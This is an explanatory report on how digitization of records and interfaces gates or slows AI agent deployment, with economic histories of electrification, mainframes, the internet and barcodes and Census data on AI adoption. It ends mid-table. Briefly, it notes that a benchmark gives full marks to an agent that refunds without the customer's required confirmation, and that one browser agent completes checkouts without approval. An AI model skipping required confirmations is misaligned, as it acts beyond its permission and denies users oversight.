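# Digitized Environments and the Spread of AI Agents

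## What makes an environment usable by a software agent?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with ordinary software that passes the model's requests to other programs and returns their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which needs exact instructions. An agent can work from vague instructions and deals directly with the world, for example with a flight-booking site.

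There is no sharp line between agents and other software, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set criteria for choosing the 30 products it surveyed. Each had to be able to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls (single actions that an agent requests through a tool) on its own toward a broad goal, handle new kinds of task, and write to a computer as well as read from it. Write access matters most for the spread of agents, because a program that can only read relies on someone else to make every change.

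An agent's environment is the systems, records, people and physical things it must read or change to finish a task. Most workplaces contain paper, shelves and customers as well as databases, so much of a typical environment lies outside any computer. According to the gating claim, digitization (converting records and actions into forms computers can handle) determines where and when organizations deploy agents. The plausibility of this claim depends a good deal on what digitization has to include.

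### The loop

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop. On each turn, the model receives a text containing the goal, the history so far and a list of tools. It produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as "look up order" and an order number. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces either another call or a final answer. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes these results as the "ground truth" by which an agent assesses its progress. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its budget.

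Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote the loop down formally. Part of their benchmark is a simulated online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where one language model plays the customer and another works as the service agent. If *s* is the content of the shop's database and *a* is a tool call, the shop's software computes

(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*)

where *s′* is the database after the call and *o* is the text that comes back. The agent never sees *s*. It sees only the returned texts, and it can change the database only through the seven tools on its list that write; the other eight do not. Real firms are in the same position. All of a firm's records may sit on computers, and an agent still reaches only the part that some tool exposes.

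### Screens, command lines, APIs and MCP

People mostly operate software through a graphical screen with buttons, menus and forms. A computer-use agent can do the same, reading the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard as a person would. The alternative is a machine interface, a documented way for one program to operate another. The oldest kind still in everyday use is the command line, a window in which the user types an instruction, such as "copy this file to that folder", and gets text back. With an API (application programming interface), a program sends a request with fixed fields to a fixed address and gets a predictable reply.

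Merchants who use the payments company Stripe can refund a customer through a website or an API, as Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes. On the website, called the Dashboard, a clerk finds the payment, opens a menu, selects "Refund payment", changes the amount if only part of the money is due, picks a reason and clicks "Refund". Through the API, a program sends one message to a fixed web address, so it doesn't have to find a button or risk misreading a page layout. The message contains a secret key, the payment's identification number and, for a partial refund, the amount in cents.

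APIs differ from one another, though, so connecting ten AI applications to fifty business systems may require five hundred connectors, each a piece of software that links an agent to one particular system. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application and each system needs only one adapter, or sixty in all. The owner of a system runs an MCP server, a program that sends the agent a list of tools with a plain-language description of each and then carries out the agent's calls. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 20 support MCP. The standard doesn't create an interface where none exists, and someone still has to write the code that gives the server access to the system.

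All these routes are in use. In the same survey, all five browser agents click and type, four products work through files and a command line, and eight of the 13 products for businesses act through connectors and record updates. Some agents combine them. Claw Times reported that, with a feature Anthropic launched in March 2026, Claude first looks for a connector to the application and uses the screen if it finds none.

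### Four levels of digitization

| Level | What is digital | Everyday case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | A market trader writes debts in a paper notebook |
| 1 | The records; people act off-screen | A warehouse lists its stock in a spreadsheet, and a worker fetches the goods |
| 2 | Records and actions, through a screen made for people | A library member renews a book on the library's website |
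| 3 | Records and actions, through a machine interface | A weather app fetches the forecast from a weather service's API |

Levels apply to individual actions more than to organizations. For example, Stripe lets a business create a card refund by API but cancel one only on the Dashboard, so creating a refund is at level 3 and canceling it is at level 2.

Physical equipment can also reach level 3. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, under which laboratory instruments accept simple commands to read a value ("get temperature") or write one ("set temperature"). Agents have used it to run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms.

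### Permission and a way to check

An agent also needs two other things that digitization does not provide. One is permission to act. An agent is not a legal person, so somebody has to answer for what it does. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", a process that links an agent or its actions to a human or a company. Day-to-day permission requires more detailed rules. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the policy for the simulated shop's agent, which must establish who the customer is even if the customer supplies a user ID. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details of any cancellation, return or exchange and obtain an explicit yes. It must also pass the customer to a human when a request exceeds its powers. Software enforces some such rules. For example, τ-bench returns an error if a payment method is not in the customer's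 profile. Other rules exist only as text, so an agent can break them.

An agent can lack permission to act even where everything is digital. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, describes the telecom tasks now in the benchmark, in which the agent troubleshoots a customer's mobile phone. The customer has a separate set of tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

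The other condition is a way to check the result. Anthropic says coding suits agents so well partly because automated tests show whether the program works, and the agent can use a failed test as feedback for its next attempt. Yao and colleagues check an agent's work in their simulated shop by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome. They acknowledge that this misses some policy violations, since an agent can issue the right refund without asking the customer first and still get full marks. Good checks also need maintenance. According to *J-tau*, τ-bench still contains, after revisions, tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single right answer, even though researchers built the shop so that results could be checked.

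In physical work, an agent often can't tell from the returned text what went wrong. Anthropic reports that when protein samples foamed during tests at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude to conclude that the errors were physical failures and not software bugs.

### One refund at each level

Suppose a customer brings back a lamp that cost $40 and wants the money.

At level 0, the seller runs a market stall with a cash box and paper receipts, so the agent has no digital records to read. If the stallholder types in the facts, the agent can explain the usual rules on returns or draft a polite reply. The stallholder still has to find the receipt, inspect the lamp and hand back the cash.

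At level 1, a shop keeps its sales in a spreadsheet but pays refunds from the till. Without help, the agent can find the sale, compare its date with the return period, work out the refund and write an instruction for the clerk. The clerk has to pay the refund, and the agent can't tell whether the clerk has done so unless somebody enters it in the spreadsheet.

At level 2, the shop uses a payment website such as Stripe's Dashboard, and a computer-use agent with a login can do the clerk's clicking itself. Whether a person steps in now depends on how the developer built the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked its user to approve sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser completed the task without approval. The agent checks the result by reading the payment's status on the page.

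At level 3 the agent sends one request, and nothing technical requires a person, but Stripe still requires one for some actions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the manual for Stripe's MCP server, lists "Create refund" among the actions that need human confirmation when an agent works under a person's own sign-in. The agent passes on a link, and the person reviews and approves the request on the Dashboard, then has to tell the agent to try again. An unapproved request expires after 24 hours. For software that needs lasting access of its own, Stripe issues separate agent keys, and it advises businesses to attach only the permissions the job needs.

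Levels 1 and 3 both involve a person, but for different reasons. At level 1, a clerk works the till because no software can move the money, and replacing the clerk takes new equipment. At level 3, someone gives approval on the Dashboard because Stripe requires it, a rule Stripe could drop at any time. Anyone who counts "human involvement" without separating these cases will overestimate how much digitization remains to be done.

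Checking the result is still awkward at level 3. The API returns a status at once, but the customer's bank can still reject the refund, and Stripe says the money can take up to 30 days to come back. Stripe then sends a failure notice, and the merchant must find another way to pay the customer. If the agent's loop ended with the first reply, its record will wrongly show a successful refund unless someone has arranged for the notice to start a new loop. A payment interface also can't establish whether the lamp came back undamaged, so a person has to inspect it and enter the answer.

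### Gates and costs

A gate is a condition without which nothing happens. A cost makes the same thing happen later, or less. Suppose a business deploys an agent when

*v* > *c* + *k*

where *v* is the value of the work, *c* is the expense of making the environment usable and *k* is everything else, such as training staff and checking results. If digitization is a cost, a large enough *v* overcomes it. If it is a gate, no *v* does. The informative cases are therefore tasks with a high payoff and poor digitization, where one can look whether anybody deployed an agent regardless.

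The Model Hardware Standard involves both a cost and a gate. Connecting a laboratory's instruments typically takes weeks or months, and Anthropic reports that the standard cuts this to hours or minutes, which lowers *c*. The standard does not work with devices that have no programming interface, so their owners face a gate, but Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build in the missing interfaces. A gate this year may be a cost over five years, so a gating claim is hard to test without a time horizon.

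The claim comes in three strengths.

- **Strong: agents need level 3.** Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, comes close in Axios' *Software needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (May 2026): "Agents won't be using your UI, they'll be talking to your APIs." (UI means user interface, the screen.) This is a forecast of what agents will prefer, and it falls short of showing that they cannot manage otherwise. Agents doing routine work at scale in systems that offer only a screen would count against the strong version.
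- **Moderate: agents need level 2.** Steady use at level 0 or 1 would count against this, with the agent planning and people carrying out its instructions, much as in the telecom tasks. So would firms that digitize a process because they want an agent to run it. Digitization would then be a result of the demand for agents, and could hardly explain where they went first.
- **Weak: digitization is one cost among several.** This is the hardest to refute and also predicts the least. Among firms of similar size and skill, it implies a gradual rise in deployment with digitization, plus exceptions where the payoff is high. A sharp edge, with no deployment below some level however valuable the task, would count against it and in favor of a stronger version. So would the opposite finding, that digitization makes no difference among otherwise similar firms.

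All three versions describe what agents need, but none implies that digitization is enough without a capable model. The τ-bench shop is entirely at level 3, yet in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed only about 61% of the tasks there and had about a 25% chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts. Models have improved greatly since then, so a study that compares deployment across years has to separate changes in model ability from changes in the environment.

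Economists have long discussed the weak version and use two terms to describe it. A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that leads its users to invent other things. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Complementary investment is what a user must spend on equipment, data, training and reorganization before a new technology pays off. Microsoft argued in 2026 that, for agents, this investment includes turning a company's own procedures, such as how it closes its books or who approves a report, into skills that an agent can invoke. It also includes preparing data so that the agent doesn't have to work out its structure again for every question.

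## Why did earlier general-purpose technologies wait for their surroundings to change?

Economists had a theory of complementary investment long before anyone built an AI agent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) gave it its usual form in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*. Their model has one industry that makes the technology, say semiconductors, and many industries that apply it. If *z* is the quality of the chips and *T* is the quality of what a user industry has invented around them, the user industry's payoff Π depends on both, and the central assumption is that

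∂²Π / ∂*z* ∂*T* > 0

Improving a general-purpose technology raises the return on improving the products that use it, and vice versa. Better chips make better hearing aids more worthwhile to design, and a larger market for hearing aids makes it more worthwhile to improve the chips.

Neither the maker of a general-purpose technology nor the industries that use it collect the full benefit of their own work. A hearing-aid maker who buys more chips gives the chip maker a reason to improve them, and radio makers then get better chips without contributing to the improvement. The chip maker also can't charge its customers for everything they gain. So both sides invest less, and later, than they would if they could coordinate as one firm, and a promising technology can stay poor and little used because each side is waiting for the other. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and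 Trajtenberg (1996) model industries adopting a technology one after another, with the transistor as their case. In the model, each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth arrives only at the end of the sequence.

That theory is about industries. Within a firm, a more useful idea is co-invention, the inventing that users do to fit a general technology to their own work. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) counts new job definitions, new forms of organization and even new relations with suppliers as co-invention. A firm can buy a computer off the shelf but mostly can't buy these changes. They also cost more than the equipment, since hardware took only a fifth to a quarter of the budget of a typical central computing facility.

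Co-invention implies that the firms with the most to gain from a technology can be the last to adopt it. Their existing systems often reach furthest into the organization, so they also have the most to reinvent. These firms adopt last if the costs of co-invention vary more across firms than the benefits do.

### The J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the statistics by which people judge whether a technology is working. Statisticians estimate productivity growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. They count a new machine as output in the year someone builds it. They mostly don't count a redesigned process or a trained team, although a firm spends wages and machine time on these too and expects them to earn money for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, work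 out the error that results. With its terms collected, their formula is

Δ = *η*(*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>I</sub>) + (1 − *η*) *s*<sub>U</sub> *g*<sub>U</sub>

Here Δ is measured productivity growth, *g*<sub>A</sub>, minus true productivity growth. Uncounted investment makes up a share *η* of true output and grows at the rate *g*<sub>I</sub>. The stock of uncounted assets earns income equal to a share *s*<sub>U</sub> of measured output and grows at the rate *g*<sub>U</sub>.

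The first term is negative while firms are building assets quickly, because workers are spending their time on assets that statisticians don't count. The second is positive because the finished assets help produce measured goods, and statisticians attribute the extra goods to productivity.

Suppose true productivity grows by 2% every year. In an early year, uncounted investment is 4% of true output and growing by 50%, while the small existing stock earns 2.5% of measured output and grows by 30%. The first term is −1.97 percentage points and the second is +0.72, so official productivity growth is 0.75%. In a later year, uncounted investment has reached 10% of true output and stopped growing, while the stock earns 18% of measured output and grows by 5%. The terms are then +0.31 and +0.81, so official growth is 3.12%, even though true growth is still 2%.

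So the "J" primarily reflects an error in measuring productivity. Measured productivity can dip when firms are building something valuable, but it also dips when they spend heavily on a useless technology, and in that case it doesn't rise afterward.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use stock market values to estimate the missing assets. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the excess may be the value of assets missing from its accounts. They lack the firm-level data to estimate this for computer hardware and software, so they use a ratio from earlier research of about ten dollars of market value per dollar of recorded investment. On that assumption, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, mostly because of software. The exact figure deserves little weight, because smaller ratios give smaller corrections and share prices also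 reflect optimism and market power.

The correction also does not explain the slowdown that prompted much of the interest in it. Official productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. The corrected series falls from 2.20% to 0.71%, a slightly bigger drop.

The historical lags don't follow a fixed schedule either. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics, while electricity and computing each went through about 25 years of slow productivity growth before a decade of faster growth. These lengths depend heavily on the starting date chosen. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the electricity and computer eras and finds that electrification spread more broadly, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. Census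 records of individual firms give a more direct test than national totals.

### An adoption threshold in numbers

The J-curve leaves open when any particular firm moves. Take the rule that a business adopts when *v* > *c* + *k*, and set aside *k*, the expense of training and checking. If the technology saves the firm *s* dollars a year and the firm discounts the future at a rate *r*, a saving that continues indefinitely is worth *v* = *s*/*r* today. The firm adopts when

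*s*/*r* > *c*

where *c* is the one-off cost of preparing its environment. At a discount rate of 10%, a saving of $50,000 a year is worth $500,000. A firm that can prepare for $300,000 goes ahead and a firm that needs $2 million doesn't.

Now suppose the technology improves, so that the yearly saving starts at $10,000 and doubles every five years. The rule stays the same if firms foresee this growth, because a firm that can wait a year does best to start only when the current year's saving covers a year's interest on the cost. Every firm gets the same saving, but preparation costs differ. The median cost is $1 million, and about two-thirds of firms face a cost between $316,000 and $3.16 million. The logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve.

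| Year | Yearly saving | Value today | Firms that have adopted | The same, if preparation costs a tenth as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | $20,000 | $200,000 | 8% | 73% |
| 10 | $40,000 | $400,000 | 21% | 89% |
| 15 | $80,000 | $800,000 | 42% | 96% |
| 20 | $160,000 | $1.6 million | 66% | 99% |
| 25 | $320,000 | $3.2 million | 84% | over 99% |

Adoption takes a generation because costs vary across firms, even though every firm is well informed and adopts as soon as doing so is profitable. If every firm faced the median cost, they would all adopt together, a little before year 17.

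A tenfold fall in *c* has the same effect on adoption as a tenfold rise in the saving, which would take 3.3 doublings, or almost 17 years. If the fall comes unexpectedly in year 10, adoption jumps from 21% to 89%. But it doesn't help firms that face a gate. If 30% of firms cannot prepare at any price, adoption levels off at 70%, however cheap preparation becomes for the rest.

An expected fall in the cost of preparation has the opposite effect at first, because it gives firms a good reason to wait. Suppose preparing would cost a firm $1 million now, and the firm expects that to fall to $700,000 next year. By waiting, it saves $300,000 on the price and $100,000 in interest, so it should wait until being prepared would save it at least $400,000 a year. If it expected no fall in cost, a yearly saving of $100,000 would be enough.

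The example also shows why we can't tell from a diffusion curve what firms were waiting for. The curve rises in the same way whether *s* rises (the technology gets better or cheaper) or *c* falls (the surroundings become readier). Comparing firms in the same year is more informative, because they can all buy the same technology at roughly the same price.

### Factory electrification, 1883 to 1929

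A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers abandoned this arrangement, drawing on engineering journals of the time.

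Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and for the next decade owners mostly replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned 1,200 looms through the old shafting. In the 1890s some owners went further and divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors that together turned about a mile of shafting. Before 1900, a few manufacturers took the final step of putting a motor on each machine and removing the shafts.

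Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

The direct saving from all this was small. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about half a percent to 3% of production costs, so even the best case saved less than 1% of the total. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. Once the shafts were gone, owners could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Manufacturers reporting at a technical meeting probably had better results than most, but productivity growth also sped up nationally, with manufacturing output per hour rising by 1.3%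 a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after.

The factory owners paid for nearly everything. Separate motors needed five to seven times the combined capacity of one motor driving the same group of machines, because each had to handle its own machine's peak load. Many owners also built their own power supply, and 60 to 70% of the motor capacity in factories ran on self-generated electricity between 1899 and 1909.

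*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) explains why owners took so long to rebuild their factories around electric power. It did not pay to scrap a serviceable building for a better layout. Fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway made the change first.

Little of the early delay in adopting electric motors was a wait for surroundings to change. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large plants still did better with steam engines. A mill owner who kept his steam engine that year was either waiting for cheaper electricity or not waiting at all. The limits of motors and the price of electricity explain less of the delay after about 1900, when good motors were on sale and firms that rebuilt around them reported large gains. Yet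 group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with an electric motor until 1962. Because electricity also kept getting cheaper, the national shares don't show how much of the later delay came from waiting for cheaper power and how much from waiting for surroundings to change.

### From mainframes to client/server computing, 1989 to 1994

The evidence on computers is better because it follows individual sites. In the 1980s, large organizations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, large central computers that staff used through simple terminals. By the end of the decade, engineers could demonstrate client/server computing, which divides the work between desktop computers and shared machines that hold the data. Mainframe systems were hard to use and slow to change, and the trade press expected a quick switch.

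Bresnahan and Greenstein tracked 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of large computing sites in the United States. By the end of 1994, 60% had bought some server-class hardware, or 42% on a stricter definition that counts only machines running particular software. Only 15% had removed their last mainframe. About a fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey, so the true shares are probably a little higher. Most sites that moved put new applications on the servers and left the old ones on the mainframes, and total mainframe capacity kept growing.

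The sites had to rewrite their software and often redesign the jobs of the people who used it. Their programmers mostly knew mainframes, because people who knew the new systems cost more. Some sites ran both systems until they trusted the new one, which could mean paying for both for many months, when such systems cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Software companies bore some of the expense. IBM and the other mainframe makers rewrote their main programs to run on servers, but small firms with specialized products often found this unprofitable, and their customers were slower to give up the mainframe.

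Sites seem to have put off replacing their mainframes more because people needed time to work out how to rewrite their programs than because they were resisting the change. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that sites with close ties to their mainframe's maker started later but then finished about as fast as others. Sites with a lot of in-house software in complex systems also started late, and one standard deviation more of it lengthened the wait by 10 to 15%, but it did not delay the removal of the last mainframe. At the time, many people blamed the delay on IBM supposedly locking in its customers, or on computing departments protecting their jobs, but either explanation implies that the affected sites should also have been slow to finish.

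Complexity predicted delay throughout. Sites that used their computers for scientific calculation, with few links to the rest of the organization, moved first. Sites that had written their own software for large shared databases moved last, and the expected waiting times of the two groups differed by more than 25%. The slow group included banks, insurers, and state and local governments, and made up perhaps 45% of all sites. Bresnahan and Greenstein judge that these sites had the most to gain in the long run.

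This is the strongest evidence in any of the histories that surroundings matter separately from the technology, because all the sites could buy the same servers in the same year. It isn't conclusive, because a bank that runs cash machines can't tolerate failures that a geology department could, so the bank may have been waiting for a more reliable product. The study doesn't directly measure the quality or price of the new systems and uses the passage of time as a proxy. Sites did find the switch easier as the years went by, which suggests that they were waiting partly for better or cheaper systems and partly for their surroundings to change.

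### The internet and the barcode

The commercial internet shows that the answer can depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002), in *Digital Dispersion*, used a survey of 86,879 American business sites with at least 100 employees. At the end of 2000, only about five years after the internet opened fully to commerce, some 89% of the sites used it for basic purposes such as email and browsing, and about 13% for advanced purposes such as electronic commerce.

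Both groups had the same network available. For email, a site needed only a subscription and personal computers, which it usually had. For electronic commerce, it also had to connect its web pages to its stock records, payments and deliveries, and pay for most of that work itself. In related work, the same three economists found that, among comparable businesses, basic use was at least as common outside the big cities as in them, while advanced use was concentrated in the cities, where a firm could more easily hire help. A wait for better internet technology would not by itself explain that pattern, because businesses in small towns could use the same software but had fewer people to fit it to their operations.

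Barcodes required changes to both packaging and shops, which different companies controlled. Food manufacturers had to print the symbol on their packages, and shops had to install scanners and a computer holding the prices. Neither group had much reason to go first. The industry agreed on a symbol in 1973, and a supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first item in June 1974. Ten years later, only a minority of American supermarkets had scanners.

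Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, concludes that low profitability held scanners back more than any failure of stores and manufacturers to coordinate. Early scanners raised a store's labor productivity by about 4.5% in the first few years, a small gain next to the cost of the equipment. Some states also required shops to keep putting a price sticker on every item, which reduced the savings. The gain was larger in stores that sold more packaged goods, so the labels did matter, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, in which each side waits for the other, explains at most part of the delay. Most shops were waiting for a cheaper technology that could also do more than speed up the checkout.

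The missing label was also less of a gate than it sounds. When a can had no barcode, the cashier typed in the price.

### Why chatbots did not have to wait

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website at the end of November 2022. Two months later it had 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate reported by Reuters. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports an August 2024 survey in which about 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Adoption had reached only about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commerce, and for the personal computer three years after IBM's first model.

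In terms of the threshold, *c* was close to zero because users already had a phone or a computer, a browser and an email address to sign up with, and they knew how to type a message. The chatbot needed no other access, because users gave it the text and took the answer wherever it was needed. A chatbot can therefore help with work at any level of digitization.

This technology also needed the right surroundings, but other people had spent decades building them for other purposes, and counting from 2022 leaves that time out. The survey also measures something very different from Devine's figures. It counts someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe as a user, whereas a factory that owned one small motor in 1899 barely changed the share of horsepower. Basic internet use is a closer comparison, and it spread through American business nearly as fast as firms could sign up.

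Chatbots were easy to adopt because a person could enter their answers into a firm's records. When an agent has to change a record itself, the firm must supply the access, permissions and checks. In that respect, agents resemble electronic commerce more than email.

### How far the comparison carries over to agents

Some lessons from earlier technologies should apply fairly directly to agents. Early adopters are likely to fit agents into existing arrangements, as the mill in Taftville did with the technology of its time. A computer-use agent that clicks through a page designed for a clerk is much like the motor in the basement. It saves some labor but leaves everything around it unchanged. If factories are a guide, the larger gains will come later, from redesigning the work. Engineering and software teams will probably adopt agents before banks and governments do, even where the banks have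 more to gain. A count of firms that "use agents" will mix light uses with deep ones, as a count of firms that "used the internet" did in 2000.

The time scales are much less likely to transfer to AI agents. In the worked example, the yearly saving doubles every five years. If improvements in AI models made it double every year, the changes in the table would take five years instead of 25, even with the same cost of preparation. Fast improvement also makes it harder to tell why firms are waiting, since they may just expect a better model soon.

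With agents, one company's spending on preparation can also lower *c* for many others. When Stripe builds an interface for agents, every merchant on Stripe can use it, whereas every factory owner had to pay to rearrange his own floor, and one owner's new layout did nothing for the next. Shared interfaces could bring something like the tenfold fall in the last column of the table, at least for firms that run on standard software. Experience at the mainframe sites suggests that firms with custom systems would be left out. Vendors with large markets rewrote their programs for everyone, but nobody outside a firm could rewrite what it had built for itself. For agents, the things outsiders can't prepare include unwritten procedures as well as old code.

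Unlike an electric motor, which could not rewire a factory, an agent that writes software may be able to build some of the connections it lacks. If it can do so cheaply, preparing its surroundings becomes another task for the technology, and the distinction between *s* and *c* becomes less clear.

The choice of cases is also biased. Electricity, client/server computing, the internet and the barcode all eventually succeeded, which is why economists studied them. Technologies whose surroundings never changed to suit them left fewer records, so these four histories show that a technology can succeed after a slow start, but not how often that happens.

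None of the four cases fits the strong or the moderate gating claim well. Motors ran in mills that hadn't been rebuilt, companies kept mainframes running beside their new servers, and cashiers typed in prices. Unready surroundings usually reduced the payoff and delayed the deeper uses, as the weak version predicts. The main reason to think agents might be different is that people filled the gaps in all four cases, and a firm that needs a person at each gap loses part of what it wanted from an agent.

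## Did firms that digitized earlier adopt AI earlier?

Nearly all American firms that used AI early kept digital records and rented computing power over the internet, but so did most firms that didn't use AI. The evidence comes from U.S. Census Bureau surveys, which are unusually good because the law requires firms to answer and because they include many small firms that private surveys miss. But the Bureau asked about digitization and AI at the same time, so the answers don't record which firms digitized first. Economists have to infer the order from how common each technology is and which ones firms have together.

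### Records, then the cloud, then AI

Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, analyzed the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau sent to more than 850,000 private nonfarm firms. About 69% responded. The Bureau asked firms how much of their information was digital in six activities, including finance, personnel and production. It also asked which computing functions they ran on cloud services and whether they used any of nine advanced technologies. Zolas and colleagues count five of the nine as AI, including machine learning, machine vision and voice recognition.

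| Firms with at least some | Including estimates for missing answers | Without those estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital information | 90.2% | 75.6% |
| Cloud services | 78.4% | 54.1% |
| AI | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Zolas and colleagues describe digital information, cloud services and advanced technologies as a hierarchy. The great majority of firms with cloud services also had digital information, and firms with an advanced technology almost always bought cloud services. Most firms that used machine learning had several kinds of information in digital form and ran several computing functions in the cloud.

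This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 90% of all firms have digital information, about 90% of AI users would have it even if the two were unrelated. Some of the pattern may also come from the method. When a firm skipped the question on advanced technologies or answered "don't know", Zolas and colleagues estimated its answer partly from its digitization and cloud use, so these estimates create part of the hierarchy in any count that includes them.

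It is harder to dismiss the narrower finding that machine learning, machine vision and language processing were most closely associated with keeping production information in digital form and analyzing data in the cloud. Both practices are less common than keeping digital accounts. A firm can digitize its payroll without getting closer to a system that detects faulty parts, so it makes sense that the kind of digitization matters more than whether a firm has digitized anything.

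Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues used the following year's survey, which covered more than 300,000 firms and the years 2016 to 2018. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, they report that 3.2% of firms used AI and 34% used cloud computing. Their AI figure is half that of Zolas and colleagues for nearly the same period, presumably because the two surveys defined and counted AI differently. Larger firms were more likely to adopt, so the firms with AI employed 12.6% of workers. Firms that had not adopted one of the technologies in the survey often said that it cost too much or that they had no use for it. Older firms were also less likely to adopt, all else equal. They have had more time to digitize, so an early start evidently doesn't lead to advanced technology by itself.

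### What set AI users apart in manufacturing

In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 2021 data on about 28,500 manufacturing plants from a compulsory Census Bureau survey that they had helped design. Most respondents were plant managers. According to a companion study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Bureau asked about AI in six tasks, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and then separately about specific technologies such as machine vision, in case a manager had overlooked AI inside a piece of equipment.

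Although 91% of plants had some digital information and 65% used predictive analytics (statistical models that forecast from past data), only 22.8% used any AI. The average plant relied on AI for about 8% of its activity.

McElheran and colleagues combine the AI answers into an index and compare scores among plants of similar size, in the same industry, with similarly educated workers. Predictive analytics has by far the strongest link to the index. A plant one standard deviation above average in its use of predictive analytics scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI use. Managers reported their use of AI and predictive analytics for the same six tasks, so some of the overlap may only reflect a tendency among some managers to tick more boxes.

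Spending on cloud services was also linked to more AI use, but spending on computers and servers at the plant was not. A plant that spent ten times as much on cloud services as a similar plant scored about 0.03 standard deviations higher on AI use, a small but statistically reliable difference. Plants that relied on descriptive statistics, such as dashboards and summary tables, used slightly less AI. So displaying more data didn't bring a plant closer to using AI, and how the plant used its data seems to have mattered more.

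Plants whose managers closely tracked production targets and performance also used more AI, but plants that were more productive beforehand did not. Past productivity is a poor measure of digital readiness, because a factory can be very productive with whiteboards and paper cards, as many that follow Toyota's methods are. Sarah Oh Lam, reviewing the paper in Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), therefore reads too much into the productivity result when she concludes that cost, skills and proven uses matter more than general digital readiness.

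The managers also told the Bureau what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. The most common answer was cost (43%), followed by having no use for it (28%), lack of expertise (12%) and employees' attitudes (9%). Only 1% named uncertainty about regulation, and 5.5% reported no barrier because their plant already used AI widely. These categories don't include poor data or unsuitable software. A manager whose records were on paper would probably have answered "cost", or "no use" if digitizing them seemed out of the question, so the answers can't be used to separate the cost of digitizing from the other costs of adopting AI.

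### What early adoption cost

If unprepared plants lose money when they adopt AI, digitization affects how much a firm gains from AI as well as whether it adopts it. The companion study estimates AI's effect on productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) in three ways.

| Comparison | Coverage | Change in productivity for one standard deviation more AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar plants with more and less AI in 2021 | About 28,500 plants | −1.33% |
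| The same firm in 2012 and 2017 | About 55,000 firms | About −2% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having expertise | About 3% of the plants | About −44% |

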